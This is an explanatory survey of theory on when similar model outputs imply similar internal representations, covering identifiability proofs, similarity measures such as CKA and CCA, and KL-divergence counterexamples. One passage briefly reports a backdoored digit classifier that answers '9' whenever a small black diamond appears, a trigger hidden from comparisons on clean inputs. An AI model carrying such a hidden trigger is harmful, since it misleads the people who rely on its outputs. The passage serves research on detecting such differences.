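# Do models with similar outputs have similar internal representations? Distances and provable bounds

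## What it would mean for similar outputs to imply similar representations

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as an image or text into an output, often a probability for each possible label or next word. Each layer computes an intermediate vector, whose entries are called activations. This vector is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Two networks can give nearly the same outputs and still compute very different representations. Theoretical work, most of it from 2025 and 2026, studies the conditions under which close outputs guarantee close representations, and how both kinds of closeness must be measured to prove that guarantee.

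In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) devised six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and check the result, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva hard-coded each procedure as a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 models got at least 96% of cases right, so it is very hard to tell from the answers alone which procedure a model uses. It is much easier to tell from the activations. This can be measured with a score that is near 1 when representational similarity cannot be used to distinguish two groups of variants, and near 0 when it always can. The sorting procedures averaged 0.43 when compared with each other and 0.01 when compared with the counting procedures.

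### From activations to probabilities

In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) write a network as a chain of functions, $h = h_L \circ \cdots \circ h_1$, with one function per layer. The representation of an input $x$ at layer $l$ is the vector that layer outputs when the network processes $x$.

In classifiers and language models the last steps have a simple form. The network computes an embedding $f(x)$, the last vector before the output, and holds one vector $g(y)$ for every label $y$, the unembedding. Their inner product is a score, the logit $u_y(x) = f(x)^\top g(y)$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

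$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(u_y(x))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(u_{y'}(x))}$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, so theorists remove the ambiguity by centring the logits to sum to zero.

Take three labels (cat, dog, bird), embeddings with two coordinates, and one picture of a cat that goes through three models:

| Model | Embedding | Unembeddings (cat, dog, bird) | Logits | Probabilities |
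|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) | 2, 1, −3 | 0.727, 0.268, 0.005 |
| B | (4, 0.5) | (0.5, 0), (0, 2), (−0.5, −2) | 2, 1, −3 | 0.727, 0.268, 0.005 |
| C | (3, 2) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) | 3, 2, −5 | 0.731, 0.269, 0.0002 |

Model B doubles the first coordinate of model A's embedding and halves the second, and its unembeddings undo the change. If B does this for every input, its outputs are always identical to A's. Identical outputs therefore don't imply identical activations, so any sensible comparison of representations has to ignore some differences.

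Klabunde and colleagues sort the measures in the literature into two families. Functional similarity is the closeness of two models' outputs on the same inputs. Representational similarity is the closeness of their activations on the same inputs, ignoring a chosen class of transformations. Outputs can be subtracted directly because each output position refers to the same class in every model, such as "cat", whereas the coordinates of an embedding have no agreed meaning. The two kinds of measure are not interchangeable. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a measure that ignores the order of coordinates, if applied to outputs, would treat two models as equivalent even when they put all their probability on different classes.

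### The claim in epsilon-delta form

Write $D_{\text{out}}$ for a distance between outputs and $D_{\text{int}}$ for a distance between internal representations, and let $\Theta$ be a class of models. The claim is then

$$\forall \varepsilon > 0 \;\; \exists \delta > 0 \;\; \forall M, M' \in \Theta: \quad D_{\text{out}}(M, M') \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; D_{\text{int}}(M, M') \le \varepsilon .$$

Similar outputs imply similar representations in a class of models if, for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\delta > 0$ such that any two models in the class whose outputs differ by at most $\delta$ have representations within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

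Because the claim fixes $\delta$ before the models, the same $\delta$ has to work for every pair in the class. A weaker version fixes one model and lets $\delta$ depend on it. This is often enough in practice, for instance when someone wants to imitate a particular trained network. Refuting the stronger version requires one $\varepsilon > 0$ and a sequence of pairs whose outputs become arbitrarily close while their representations stay more than $\varepsilon$ apart.

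At $\delta = 0$, the question is one of identifiability, meaning whether equal outputs imply equal representations up to a stated class of transformations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theorem that, under a condition on the models, equal outputs imply equal last-layer representations up to an invertible linear map. But two networks from separate training runs almost never have exactly equal outputs, and a theorem about exact equality does not by itself cover nearly equal outputs.

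In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) consider models that all exactly minimise the same expected loss, and ask whether any two of them have representations within $\varepsilon$ of each other after some allowed transformation, such as a rotation. Their definition has no $\delta$, and $\varepsilon$ can't be chosen in advance. For a hidden layer, their bound on $\varepsilon$ depends on how strongly the layers above distort distances.

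### What has to be filled in

Whether similar outputs imply similar representations depends on the model class, the layer, the input distribution, and the distances used for outputs and for representations.

If the class contains networks of every shape, the claim fails at hidden layers, because one can insert an invertible map after some layer and its inverse immediately after that, which changes the activations between the two but not the outputs. Nielsen and colleagues work with models that share a set of labels and an embedding dimension, with more labels than dimensions, and place no restriction on the hidden layers. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, restrict the class much further, to networks that use multiplications instead of the usual activation functions. This restriction lets them compute a similarity score from the weights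 alone. The score equals 1 exactly when two models compute the same function up to a positive factor.

The choice of layer matters nearly as much. At the last layer, only an inner product and a softmax separate the representation from the output, so outputs constrain the representation fairly directly. Differences in earlier layers are harder to detect from outputs because later layers can compensate for almost any of them. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), a study of deep linear networks (networks with no nonlinear step), shows that function and hidden representations need not change together even in this simple setting, since a change in function can occur entirely in layers after the one under study.

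Both distances also depend on which inputs are used. Klabunde and colleagues warn that models may agree closely only because the inputs are easy, and that unusual inputs tend to bring out differences. Backdoors are the extreme case. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network on photographs of house numbers and taught it to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the picture. Comparing outputs on clean pictures would not reveal the change. Averaging over inputs, as Nielsen and colleagues do, can also hide a large discrepancy on a rare input, whereas Nelson and colleagues require closeness on essentially every input.

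The claim also depends on how we measure output distance. The survey lists measures that compare only accuracy, count how often the top labels disagree, or compare whole probability vectors. Models A and C agree on the top label, so counting disagreements gives a distance of zero on this picture, although their logits differ by 1, 1 and 2. A coarse output distance makes the claim harder to prove, because more pairs of models count as having similar outputs.

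By contrast, the more differences the representational distance ignores, the easier the claim is to prove and the less informative it is. The claim is trivially true if the distance is zero for every pair of models, and false if the distance counts A and B as different.

### Existence, rates and the converse

A proof that some $\delta$ exists can be of almost no practical use if it doesn't show how large $\delta$ is. Suppose the weights range over a closed and bounded set, both distances vary continuously with the weights, and equal outputs always force equal representations. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, consider the set of all pairs of models whose representations differ by at least $\varepsilon$. This set is also closed and bounded, and the output distance is never zero on it. A continuous function attains its minimum on such a set, so the minimum output distance is positive, and any positive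 $\delta$ below it works. This proves that $\delta$ exists but doesn't show whether it is 0.1 or $10^{-40}$.

Ideally, we would have a rate such as $D_{\text{int}} \le C \cdot D_{\text{out}}$, with a constant $C$ that is computable and not enormous. Nielsen and colleagues prove a bound of this form for the last layer, where $D_{\text{out}}$ is the logit distance, the root mean squared difference between two models' centred logits. They also show that if no label's probability falls below a floor $\tau$, the squared logit distance is at most $4(\log \tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL divergence, a common output distance defined below. This rate is explicit but of little use, because with 50,000 possible tokens the floor cannot exceed 0.00002, which makes the factor at least 23 million.

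The converse claim, that similar representations imply similar outputs, is mostly easier to establish. Klabunde and colleagues reason that if two models behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) uses information to make the asymmetry between the two claims precise. It calls two representations similar when each contains all the information about the input that the other contains, and functionally similar for a task when each contains all the information about the right answer that the other contains. Since the answer is a function of the input, representational similarity implies functional similarity. Functional similarity does not imply representational similarity, because two digit classifiers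 can agree on every digit while only one of them encodes the ink colour.

That does not settle the epsilon-delta claim, because Almudévar and Ortega's functional similarity concerns what an ideal readout could extract from a representation, and two models can be similar in this sense while giving different outputs. Their framework does suggest a route to a positive answer. They prove that similarity on a task implies similarity on any coarser version of it, and reconstructing the input is the finest task. By the same logic, agreement on a full vector of probabilities over thousands of tokens should constrain the representations far more than agreement on the top label.

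A weak enough notion of functional agreement guarantees almost nothing about internal representations. Researchers often test whether two networks are compatible by stitching: they run the lower layers of one network, pass the result through a small trained adapter, and finish with the upper layers of the other. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched models trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers. Stitching even succeeded with clustered random noise. The adapter is partly responsible for these successes, so they are not counterexamples for stricter output distances.

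### KL divergence, the usual first choice

For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same labels, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} .$$

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the first distribution. To compare models, we also average it over inputs. It is zero exactly when the distributions are equal, but it is not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the strict sense. In the example above, the KL divergence from A to C is only 0.01, even though C makes "bird" twenty times less likely than A does, because the log of that ratio has a weight of just 0.005.

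People try KL divergence first because they already minimise it in training. Classifiers and language models usually train on the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log q(y)$ over the correct labels. As Nielsen and colleagues spell out, when the data come from a distribution that the model class contains, the KL divergence from that distribution to a model equals the model's excess loss over the best achievable. With an epsilon-delta guarantee for KL, anyone who had trained two models to near-optimal loss would therefore know, with little extra work, something about how similar their representations are. Without further assumptions there is no such guarantee, since models can be arbitrarily close in KL while no invertible linear map brings their representations close to each other.

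### Three demands on a distance

Better distances must meet three requirements. First, a small output distance must provably imply a small representational distance, preferably with a known rate. Second, the representational distance must measure differences in the information and structure that later layers or an outside observer can use, and ignore arbitrary differences in scale or coordinates. Third, it must be possible to estimate both distances from few samples, because nobody can run a large model on every input.

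The demands conflict. Ignoring more differences makes a bound easier to prove but can discard the structure one cares about. Giving more weight to improbable labels can make a bound hold where it otherwise would fail, but then a few unusual inputs may dominate the average, and a stable estimate needs many samples.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose somewhat different criteria: a measure should depend on the model and not on sampled data, should ignore weight changes that leave the function unchanged, and should be efficient to compute at scale. Independence from data is stricter than needing few samples, and they doubt that any tractable measure for ordinary networks meets all three criteria. They don't require a provable link from outputs to hidden activations. Their score compares whole functions and, by design, does not depend on whether a mechanism sits in one neuron or is spread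 over many layers.

Klabunde and colleagues define 53 measures in their survey and find that few studies compare them systematically. Different representational measures can give materially different results for the same pair of models, and it is often unclear which ones detect the differences that matter for a given use. Scores are also hard to interpret. Two vectors 18 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.95, which sounds nearly identical, and for some measures the score of two random representations depends on the number of dimensions. Changing the representation of a single input can substantially change the score from centred kernel alignment, a popular measure. The survey concludes that one cannot generally expect functional and representational scores to correlate.

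### Who would use the answer

In distillation, a small student model is trained to reproduce the outputs of a large teacher, usually with a loss that contains a KL term. But people also use the teacher's activations, for example by training a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from them whether a statement is true. If matching outputs guaranteed matching representations up to a linear map, any concept that a linear probe could detect in the teacher would also be detectable in the student. Nielsen and colleagues argue that distillation by KL does not guarantee this, and that a student can match its teacher's predictions even when a new probe trained on the student fails to detect the concept.

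Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to recover the algorithm a network uses, have a similar stake. Their analyses take a lot of work, especially on large models. Sun and Toneva suggest analysing a small model and applying the result to a large one, if researchers can show that both use the same algorithm. They tested this on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Across model sizes, their score for how well two models match averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the families. In this test, Pythia-160M could stand in for Pythia-2.8B, which is more than fifteen times its size. Showing this still required access to both models' activations. A bound on how much representations can differ when outputs are similar would spare researchers part of that work.

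The philosopher W. V. Quine raised the general worry, long before neural networks, that two theories can make all the same predictions with radically different internal structure. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents who agree completely on the distribution of what they observe but explain it with different hidden variables. They ask when the first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whatever variable the second has chosen. The guarantee holds if each agent's variable accounts for all the dependence between the parts of what they observe, and the first agent's variable can also be recovered from each part alone. Their example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which can be read off any large chunk of the gas. Once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about another. Wentworth and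 Lorell prove that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, so agreement on predictions is not enough by itself. They also prove that the result is robust to small errors in the conditions.

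## Choosing which differences between representations to ignore

Models A and B in the table above have identical outputs because B stretches the embeddings of A and its unembeddings undo the stretch. The same construction works with any invertible matrix $W$. Replace every embedding $f(x)$ by $Wf(x)$ and every unembedding $g(y)$ by $W^{-\top}g(y)$, where $W^{-\top}$ is the inverse of the transpose of $W$. Then

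$$(Wf(x))^\top\, W^{-\top} g(y) = f(x)^\top W^\top W^{-\top} g(y) = f(x)^\top g(y),$$

so every logit and every probability stays the same.

So no output distance can bound the raw distance between activations. Suppose the raw distance is the average of $\|f(x) - f'(x)\|$ over inputs, and we get the second model by multiplying every embedding of the first by a number $c$ and dividing every unembedding by $c$. The two models have identical outputs, so any distance between their outputs is zero. But the raw distance is $|c-1|$ times the average length of an embedding, which we can make as large as we like by choosing $c$. A representational distance that an output distance can bound must therefore be zero for all such pairs.

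Adding the same vector to every unembedding $g(y)$ also leaves the output probabilities unchanged, because it adds the same number to every logit for a given input, and softmax cancels that number. We can remove this freedom by picking one label $y_0$, called the pivot, and working with the shifted unembeddings $\tilde g(y) = g(y) - g(y_0)$.

### Equal outputs force a linear relation

The linear identifiability theorem establishes that, under a condition on one of the models, these are the only freedoms. Take two models $(f, g)$ and $(f', g')$ with the same labels and with embeddings of dimension $m$. Suppose the first satisfies the diversity condition, which requires that its embeddings span all of $\mathbb{R}^m$ and that its shifted unembeddings do too. If the two models give every label the same probability on every input, there is an invertible matrix $W$ such that, for all $x$ and $y$,

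$$f(x) = W f'(x), \qquad \tilde g(y) = W^{-\top} \tilde g'(y).$$

The proof needs only linear algebra, and most of it follows Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. The log-probability of a label is its logit minus the log of the softmax denominator, which is the same for all labels. Subtracting the pivot's log-probability removes the denominator:

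$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y_0 \mid x) = f(x)^\top \tilde g(y).$$

The left side depends only on the outputs, which are equal, so $f(x)^\top \tilde g(y) = f'(x)^\top \tilde g'(y)$ for every input and label.

Now choose $m$ labels whose shifted unembeddings are linearly independent in the first model. The diversity condition guarantees that they exist. Let $L$ be the $m \times m$ matrix with these vectors as columns, and $L'$ the matrix for the same labels in the second model. Stacking the $m$ equations gives $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, and since $L$ is invertible,

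$$f(x) = L^{-\top} L'^\top f'(x) = W f'(x), \qquad W = L^{-\top} L'^\top.$$

The matrix $W$ contains only unembeddings, so it is the same for every input. It is also invertible, because every $f(x)$ lies in its range and these vectors span $\mathbb{R}^m$. (Roeder and colleagues assume instead that both $L$ and $L'$ are invertible. The last line of their proof also drops a transpose.)

For the unembeddings, substituting $f = Wf'$ into the earlier equation gives $f'(x)^\top W^\top \tilde g(y) = f'(x)^\top \tilde g'(y)$. The vectors $f'(x) = W^{-1}f(x)$ also span the space, so $W^\top \tilde g(y) = \tilde g'(y)$, which completes the proof.

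We can check this on models A and B with "bird" as the pivot. The shifted unembeddings of "cat" and "dog" are (2, 1) and (1, 2) in model A, and (1, 2) and (0.5, 4) in model B. The formula gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0.5 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which takes B's embedding (4, 0.5) back to A's (2, 1). Any other pivot would have given the same $W$. When outputs are only nearly equal, different choices of labels generally give different matrices.

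Theorists usually also credit the theorem to two other works, both of which also show how extra assumptions can reduce the remaining freedom. *ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) studies models built on the inner product of two learned feature vectors, and gives conditions under which the only freedom left is to rescale and reorder the features. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) concerns networks that learn many tasks at once. If each task's predictor uses only a few coordinates, training can favour representations whose coordinates correspond to separate factors of variation, such as an object's shape or colour.

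### When the diversity condition fails

A model needs at least $m+1$ labels to satisfy the diversity condition, since one label serves as the pivot. Language models have more than enough. GPT-2, for instance, has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand embedding dimensions. Roeder and colleagues add that with randomly initialised weights, the vectors have probability zero of being exactly linearly dependent. They can still be nearly dependent, in which case $L$ is almost singular and small errors in the outputs can change $W$ a lot. An image classifier with 10 classes and 512 embedding dimensions can't satisfy the condition, because its shifted unembeddings span at most nine dimensions.

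Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, work out what is left of the theorem in such cases. Let $P_F$ be the orthogonal projection onto the span of the embeddings, and $P_G$ the projection onto the span of the shifted unembeddings. Projecting a vector onto a space that already contains it changes nothing, so

$$f(x)^\top \tilde g(y) = f(x)^\top P_F P_G\, \tilde g(y).$$

The outputs depend only on the projection of the embeddings onto a subspace $\mathcal{M}$, the range of $P_F P_G$, and the projection of the shifted unembeddings onto a subspace $\mathcal{N}$, the orthogonal complement of the kernel of $P_F P_G$. Both subspaces have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. They prove that two models have equal outputs exactly when they have the same effective complexity and a matched pair of invertible linear maps connects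 their projected embeddings and unembeddings. The two models can have different embedding dimensions.

Outside $\mathcal{M}$, the embeddings of two models with the same outputs need not be linearly related. For example, suppose we add a third coordinate to model A's embeddings, equal to the squared brightness of the picture, and a zero to each unembedding. The outputs don't change and the effective complexity is still 2, but no linear map takes the old embeddings to the new ones unless squared brightness is a linear function of the first two coordinates.

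The theorem also helps explain why different language models have the same linear regularities. For example, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is often roughly parallel to the one from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues prove that two such difference vectors are parallel within $\mathcal{N}$ exactly when the log-odds between the words of one pair are the same multiple of the log-odds between the words of the other in every context. This condition depends only on outputs, so if one model satisfies it, every model with the same outputs does too.

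They prove a similar result for linear probes. Suppose that when we append the question "Is the text written in English?" to a text, the embedding of the combined text is a linear function of the original text's embedding, plus a constant. A linear probe on the original embedding can then predict how the model would divide its probability between "yes" and "no". If this relation involves only the subspaces $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{N}$, either all models with the same outputs have this property or none do. But a probe for brightness that relies on the third coordinate above could work on one model and fail on another with identical outputs. Under the diversity condition, $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{N}$ are the whole space, so the result holds without this restriction.

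Marconato and colleagues note that even perfect training would make two models' outputs equal only if the model class could express the true distribution of the data. Models that use softmax cannot do this exactly, because softmax never assigns a probability of zero and some sequences of tokens never occur in real text.

### The main measures

To compare two models, researchers run $N$ inputs through both and store the embeddings as the rows of two matrices, $R$ and $R'$. For most measures, they then subtract the mean of each column, which removes any constant shift.

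Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the columns of $R$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $R'$ that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If both matrices have $D$ columns, the mean canonical correlation is

$$\mathrm{mCCA}(R, R') = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \rho_i, \qquad \rho_i = \max_{a_i,\, b_i} \mathrm{corr}(R a_i, R' b_i).$$

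An invertible linear map of the columns leaves the set of possible weighted sums unchanged, so mCCA ignores all such maps.

Two well-known variants of mCCA are singular vector CCA (SVCCA) and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA). SVCCA first discards the directions with the least variance, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of it, and then computes mCCA. PWCCA replaces the plain average with a weighted one, weighting $\rho_i$ in proportion to $\sum_j |\langle Ra_i, R_{\cdot j}\rangle|$, where $R_{\cdot j}$ is the $j$-th column of $R$. Neither ignores all the differences that mCCA ignores. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that SVCCA ignores a linear map only if the map doesn't change which directions SVCCA keeps. PWCCA does not even ignore rotations, because its weights depend on the individual columns.

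The same paper introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a measure for neural networks. Its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(R, R') = \frac{\|R^\top R'\|_F^2}{\|R^\top R\|_F \, \|R'^\top R'\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two Gram matrices, $RR^\top$ and $R'R'^\top$, which contain the inner products between all pairs of inputs. Rotations and reflections preserve inner products, and uniform scaling cancels in the fraction. CKA ignores nothing beyond these and constant shifts, by a classical result that *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) uses in its proofs: if two sets of vectors have the same Gram matrix, an orthogonal map (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) takes one to the other.

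Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one representation onto the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

$$d_{\mathrm{Proc}}(R, R') = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \|RQ - R'\|_F = \sqrt{\|R\|_F^2 + \|R'\|_F^2 - 2\|R^\top R'\|_*}\,,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. It ignores uniform scaling only if we first divide each matrix by its norm. Unlike mCCA and CKA, it obeys the triangle inequality, so two student models that are both close to the same teacher can't be far from each other.

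Mutual nearest neighbours compares only which inputs lie close together. For each input, list its $k$ nearest neighbours in each representation. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share:

$$\mathrm{NN}_k(R, R') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k(i) \cap \mathcal{N}'_k(i)|}{k}.$$

Klabunde and colleagues describe a variant that divides by the number of distinct neighbours across the two lists. Either score can be 1 even when the relation between the representations is strongly non-linear, as long as the neighbours stay the same. But some linear maps can change either score, since stretching one axis can change which inputs are closest. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proves something similar for two measures that use only the ranking of similarities between inputs. Shifts, rotations and uniform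 scaling leave these measures unchanged, but stretching a single axis can change the ranking.

These measures can disagree. Suppose four pictures have embeddings (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2) in model A, and (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) in model B. The matrices $R^\top R'$, $R^\top R$ and $R'^\top R'$ are all diagonal, with entries (8, 8), (4, 16) and (16, 4) respectively, so CKA is $(64+64)/272 \approx 0.47$. Every picture's nearest neighbour changes between the models. For example, the first picture's nearest neighbour is the third picture in model A and the second in model B.

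| Measure | What it ignores | Score for A and B | Score for a perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|
| mCCA | Shifts, all invertible linear maps | 1 | 1 |
| CKA | Shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scale | 0.47 | 1 |
| Procrustes, after centring and dividing by the norms | Shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scale | 0.63 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbours, $k = 1$ | Any change that preserves each input's nearest neighbour | 0 | 1 |

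### The dispute over what to ignore

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure should ignore rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, but not other linear maps. They grant that the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear map, which was the original argument for measures like mCCA, but their main objection is that these maps affect training. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching the activations unevenly changes what a network learns next, whereas rotating them generally does not. A measure that ignores all invertible linear maps also discards information about which directions have high variance and how far apart the activations are. Kornblith and colleagues find that networks trained from different random starting points have similar high-variance directions, and that distances between activations are useful in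 practice, for example in transferring the style of one image to another.

There is no obvious compromise between the two positions. Every invertible linear map consists of a rotation or reflection, then a separate rescaling of each coordinate, then another rotation or reflection. A measure that ignores rotations, reflections and the rescaling of individual coordinates therefore ignores every invertible linear map.

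Kornblith and colleagues also object on practical grounds. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs in the sample, any two full-rank sets of activations are invertible linear transformations of each other, even if one consists of random numbers. A measure that ignores these transformations must then give every such pair the same score. This is a serious problem for estimation, but it disappears when the inputs greatly outnumber the neurons.

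The argument from training does not help prove the epsilon-delta claim, at least for models with unrestricted embeddings and unembeddings. Models A and B have identical outputs and a CKA of 0.47, so no output distance can guarantee a CKA close to 1. A guarantee for CKA would have to cover a smaller class of models, such as networks that gradient descent finds, and show that training determines the scale of each direction.

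At the last layer, the scale of a direction is also a poor guide to its importance, because the unembeddings can amplify it. Suppose one model's embeddings of four pictures are (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), and a second model swaps the second coordinates of the last two. The representations agree on the large coordinate but their small coordinates are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0.9999 and mCCA is 0.5. If they agreed only on the small coordinate, mCCA would still be 0.5, but CKA would be about 0.0001. Kornblith and colleagues consider it a flaw that a measure like mCCA gives both cases the same score. But if the unembeddings of "cat" and "dog" differ by (0, 100) in both models, the models with a CKA of 0.9999 disagree about cat versus dog on two of the four pictures.

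*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) takes the identifiability view that a measure should ignore exactly the transformations that leave the model's outputs unchanged. By this standard mCCA ignores too much, because it compares embeddings and unembeddings separately, whereas the theorem ties them to the same matrix $W$. For example, if we negate every embedding in model A and keep the unembeddings, mCCA and CKA between the original and changed models are both 1 for the embeddings and for the unembeddings. But the logits for the cat picture change from 2, 1 and −3 to −2, −1 and 3, so the model now gives "bird" a probability of 98%. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) also note that a perfect mCCA for both embeddings and unembeddings does not ensure equal outputs, which is one reason they define a distance, $d_{\text{rep}}$,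 that is zero exactly when a single matrix relates both the embeddings and the unembeddings of two models.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, regard the right choice as unsettled and give examples against both sides. Randomly shuffling the pixels of an image is an orthogonal map, so it doesn't change CKA, even though it destroys the spatial structure that later layers of an image network rely on. Adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation lowers CKA, although nothing useful has changed. Removing these coordinates is not an invertible map, so a rule that ignores only invertible maps would still treat the two representations as different. Marconato and colleagues' theorem does allow for removing them at the last layer if the unembeddings are zero on the noise coordinates, because these coordinates then lie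 outside $\mathcal{M}$.

Bansal and colleagues prefer stitching because the choice of adapter determines which differences to ignore. An adapter that can only reorder neurons ignores only differences in their order, while one that can apply any linear map ignores far more. In one test, they compared a network trained on labels with one trained mostly without them. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while stitching the networks added at most 3 percentage points of error. Smith and colleagues successfully stitched noise, so this small increase in error is weaker evidence of similarity than it may seem.

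The best choice may also depend on what the coordinates mean. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings whose axes are built to be interpretable, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright". Rotating these embeddings would destroy the meaning of their axes, so a measure for comparing them shouldn't ignore rotations. Alex Williams, writing for neuroscientists in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, doubts that any one measure is enough and recommends reporting several. A proof, however, requires choosing a specific measure. In their 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues use one that they can pair with an output distance and analyse, without claiming that it is the right one.

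## Why a small KL divergence is not enough

The linear identifiability theorem covers only models with exactly equal outputs. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) prove that its conclusion can fail badly for models whose outputs differ, however small the KL divergence between them. An example with four labels and two dimensions is enough to show this.

### Four labels in the plane

Suppose a classifier has the labels cat, dog, car and truck, all equally common. In model D, the four unembeddings have length $\rho$ and point at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Each picture's embedding is a vector of length 1 that points the same way as the unembedding of its correct label. Model E follows the same recipe, except that dog and car trade places:

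| Label | Unembedding in D | Embedding in D | Unembedding in E | Embedding in E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (ρ, 0) | (1, 0) | (ρ, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, ρ) | (0, 1) | (−ρ, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Car | (−ρ, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, ρ) | (0, 1) |
| Truck | (0, −ρ) | (0, −1) | (0, −ρ) | (0, −1) |

For a picture of a cat, the logits of cat, dog, car and truck are $\rho, 0, -\rho, 0$ in model D and $\rho, -\rho, 0, 0$ in model E. The softmax denominator is $e^\rho + 2 + e^{-\rho}$ in both models, so the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities is just the difference between their logits. It is $\rho$ for dog, $-\rho$ for car and zero for the other two labels. Weighting these log-ratios by model D's probabilities gives

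$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{e^\rho + 2 + e^{-\rho}} \cdot \rho \;-\; \frac{e^{-\rho}}{e^\rho + 2 + e^{-\rho}} \cdot \rho \;=\; \frac{\rho\,(1 - e^{-\rho})}{e^\rho + 2 + e^{-\rho}}.$$

Pictures of dogs, cars and trucks give the same value, so this is also the average over inputs. It is about 0.129 at $\rho = 3$ and 0.00045 at $\rho = 10$, and it tends to zero as $\rho$ grows. The KL divergence from E to D is the same, so averaging the two directions wouldn't change the value.

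The embeddings do not depend on $\rho$, and no linear map takes model D's embeddings to model E's. In model D, the embeddings of cat and car sum to zero, so their images under any linear map also sum to zero, but in model E the embeddings of cat and car sum to (1, 1). Allowing a constant shift doesn't help. In model D, cat plus car equals dog plus truck, and a linear map followed by a shift would preserve that equality, but in model E the two sums are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The best linear fit leaves half of the variance in E's embeddings unexplained.

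The mCCA between the two sets of embeddings is 0.5 for every $\rho$. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives cat, dog, car and truck the values 1, −1, −1 and 1 in both models, so the correlation is 1. Adding the coordinates gives 1, 1, −1, −1 in model D and 1, −1, 1, −1 in model E, which are uncorrelated. The mCCA is the average of these two correlations.

This difference matters for reading concepts from the embeddings. In model D, a linear probe can separate animals from vehicles perfectly by checking whether the coordinates add up to a positive number. In model E, cats and dogs lie at opposite ends of the horizontal axis, and cars and trucks lie at opposite ends of the vertical axis. No straight line separates the animals from the vehicles, so the best linear probe gets only three of the four labels right.

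### The general construction

The theorem covers embeddings of any dimension $m \ge 2$ and any number of labels from $m+1$ upwards. It concerns pairs of models that meet four conditions:

1. All unembeddings in both models have the same length $\rho$.
2. Each embedding has a positive cosine with one label's unembedding, and this cosine is strictly larger than its cosine with any other label's.
3. Each input's embedding has the same length in both models.
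4. Each input has the same most likely label in both models, and its embedding makes the same angle with that label's unembedding.

These conditions don't constrain where the other labels lie. With at least $m+2$ labels, Nielsen and colleagues permute the unembeddings among the labels and move each cluster of embeddings along with its label. With exactly $m+1$ labels, they move one label's unembedding to a new direction and rotate its cluster to match. Each input keeps its most likely label, but the outputs change, and the ranking of the other labels can be quite different. Permuting the labels therefore differs from reordering the coordinates of the representation, which is a linear map and can leave the outputs unchanged.

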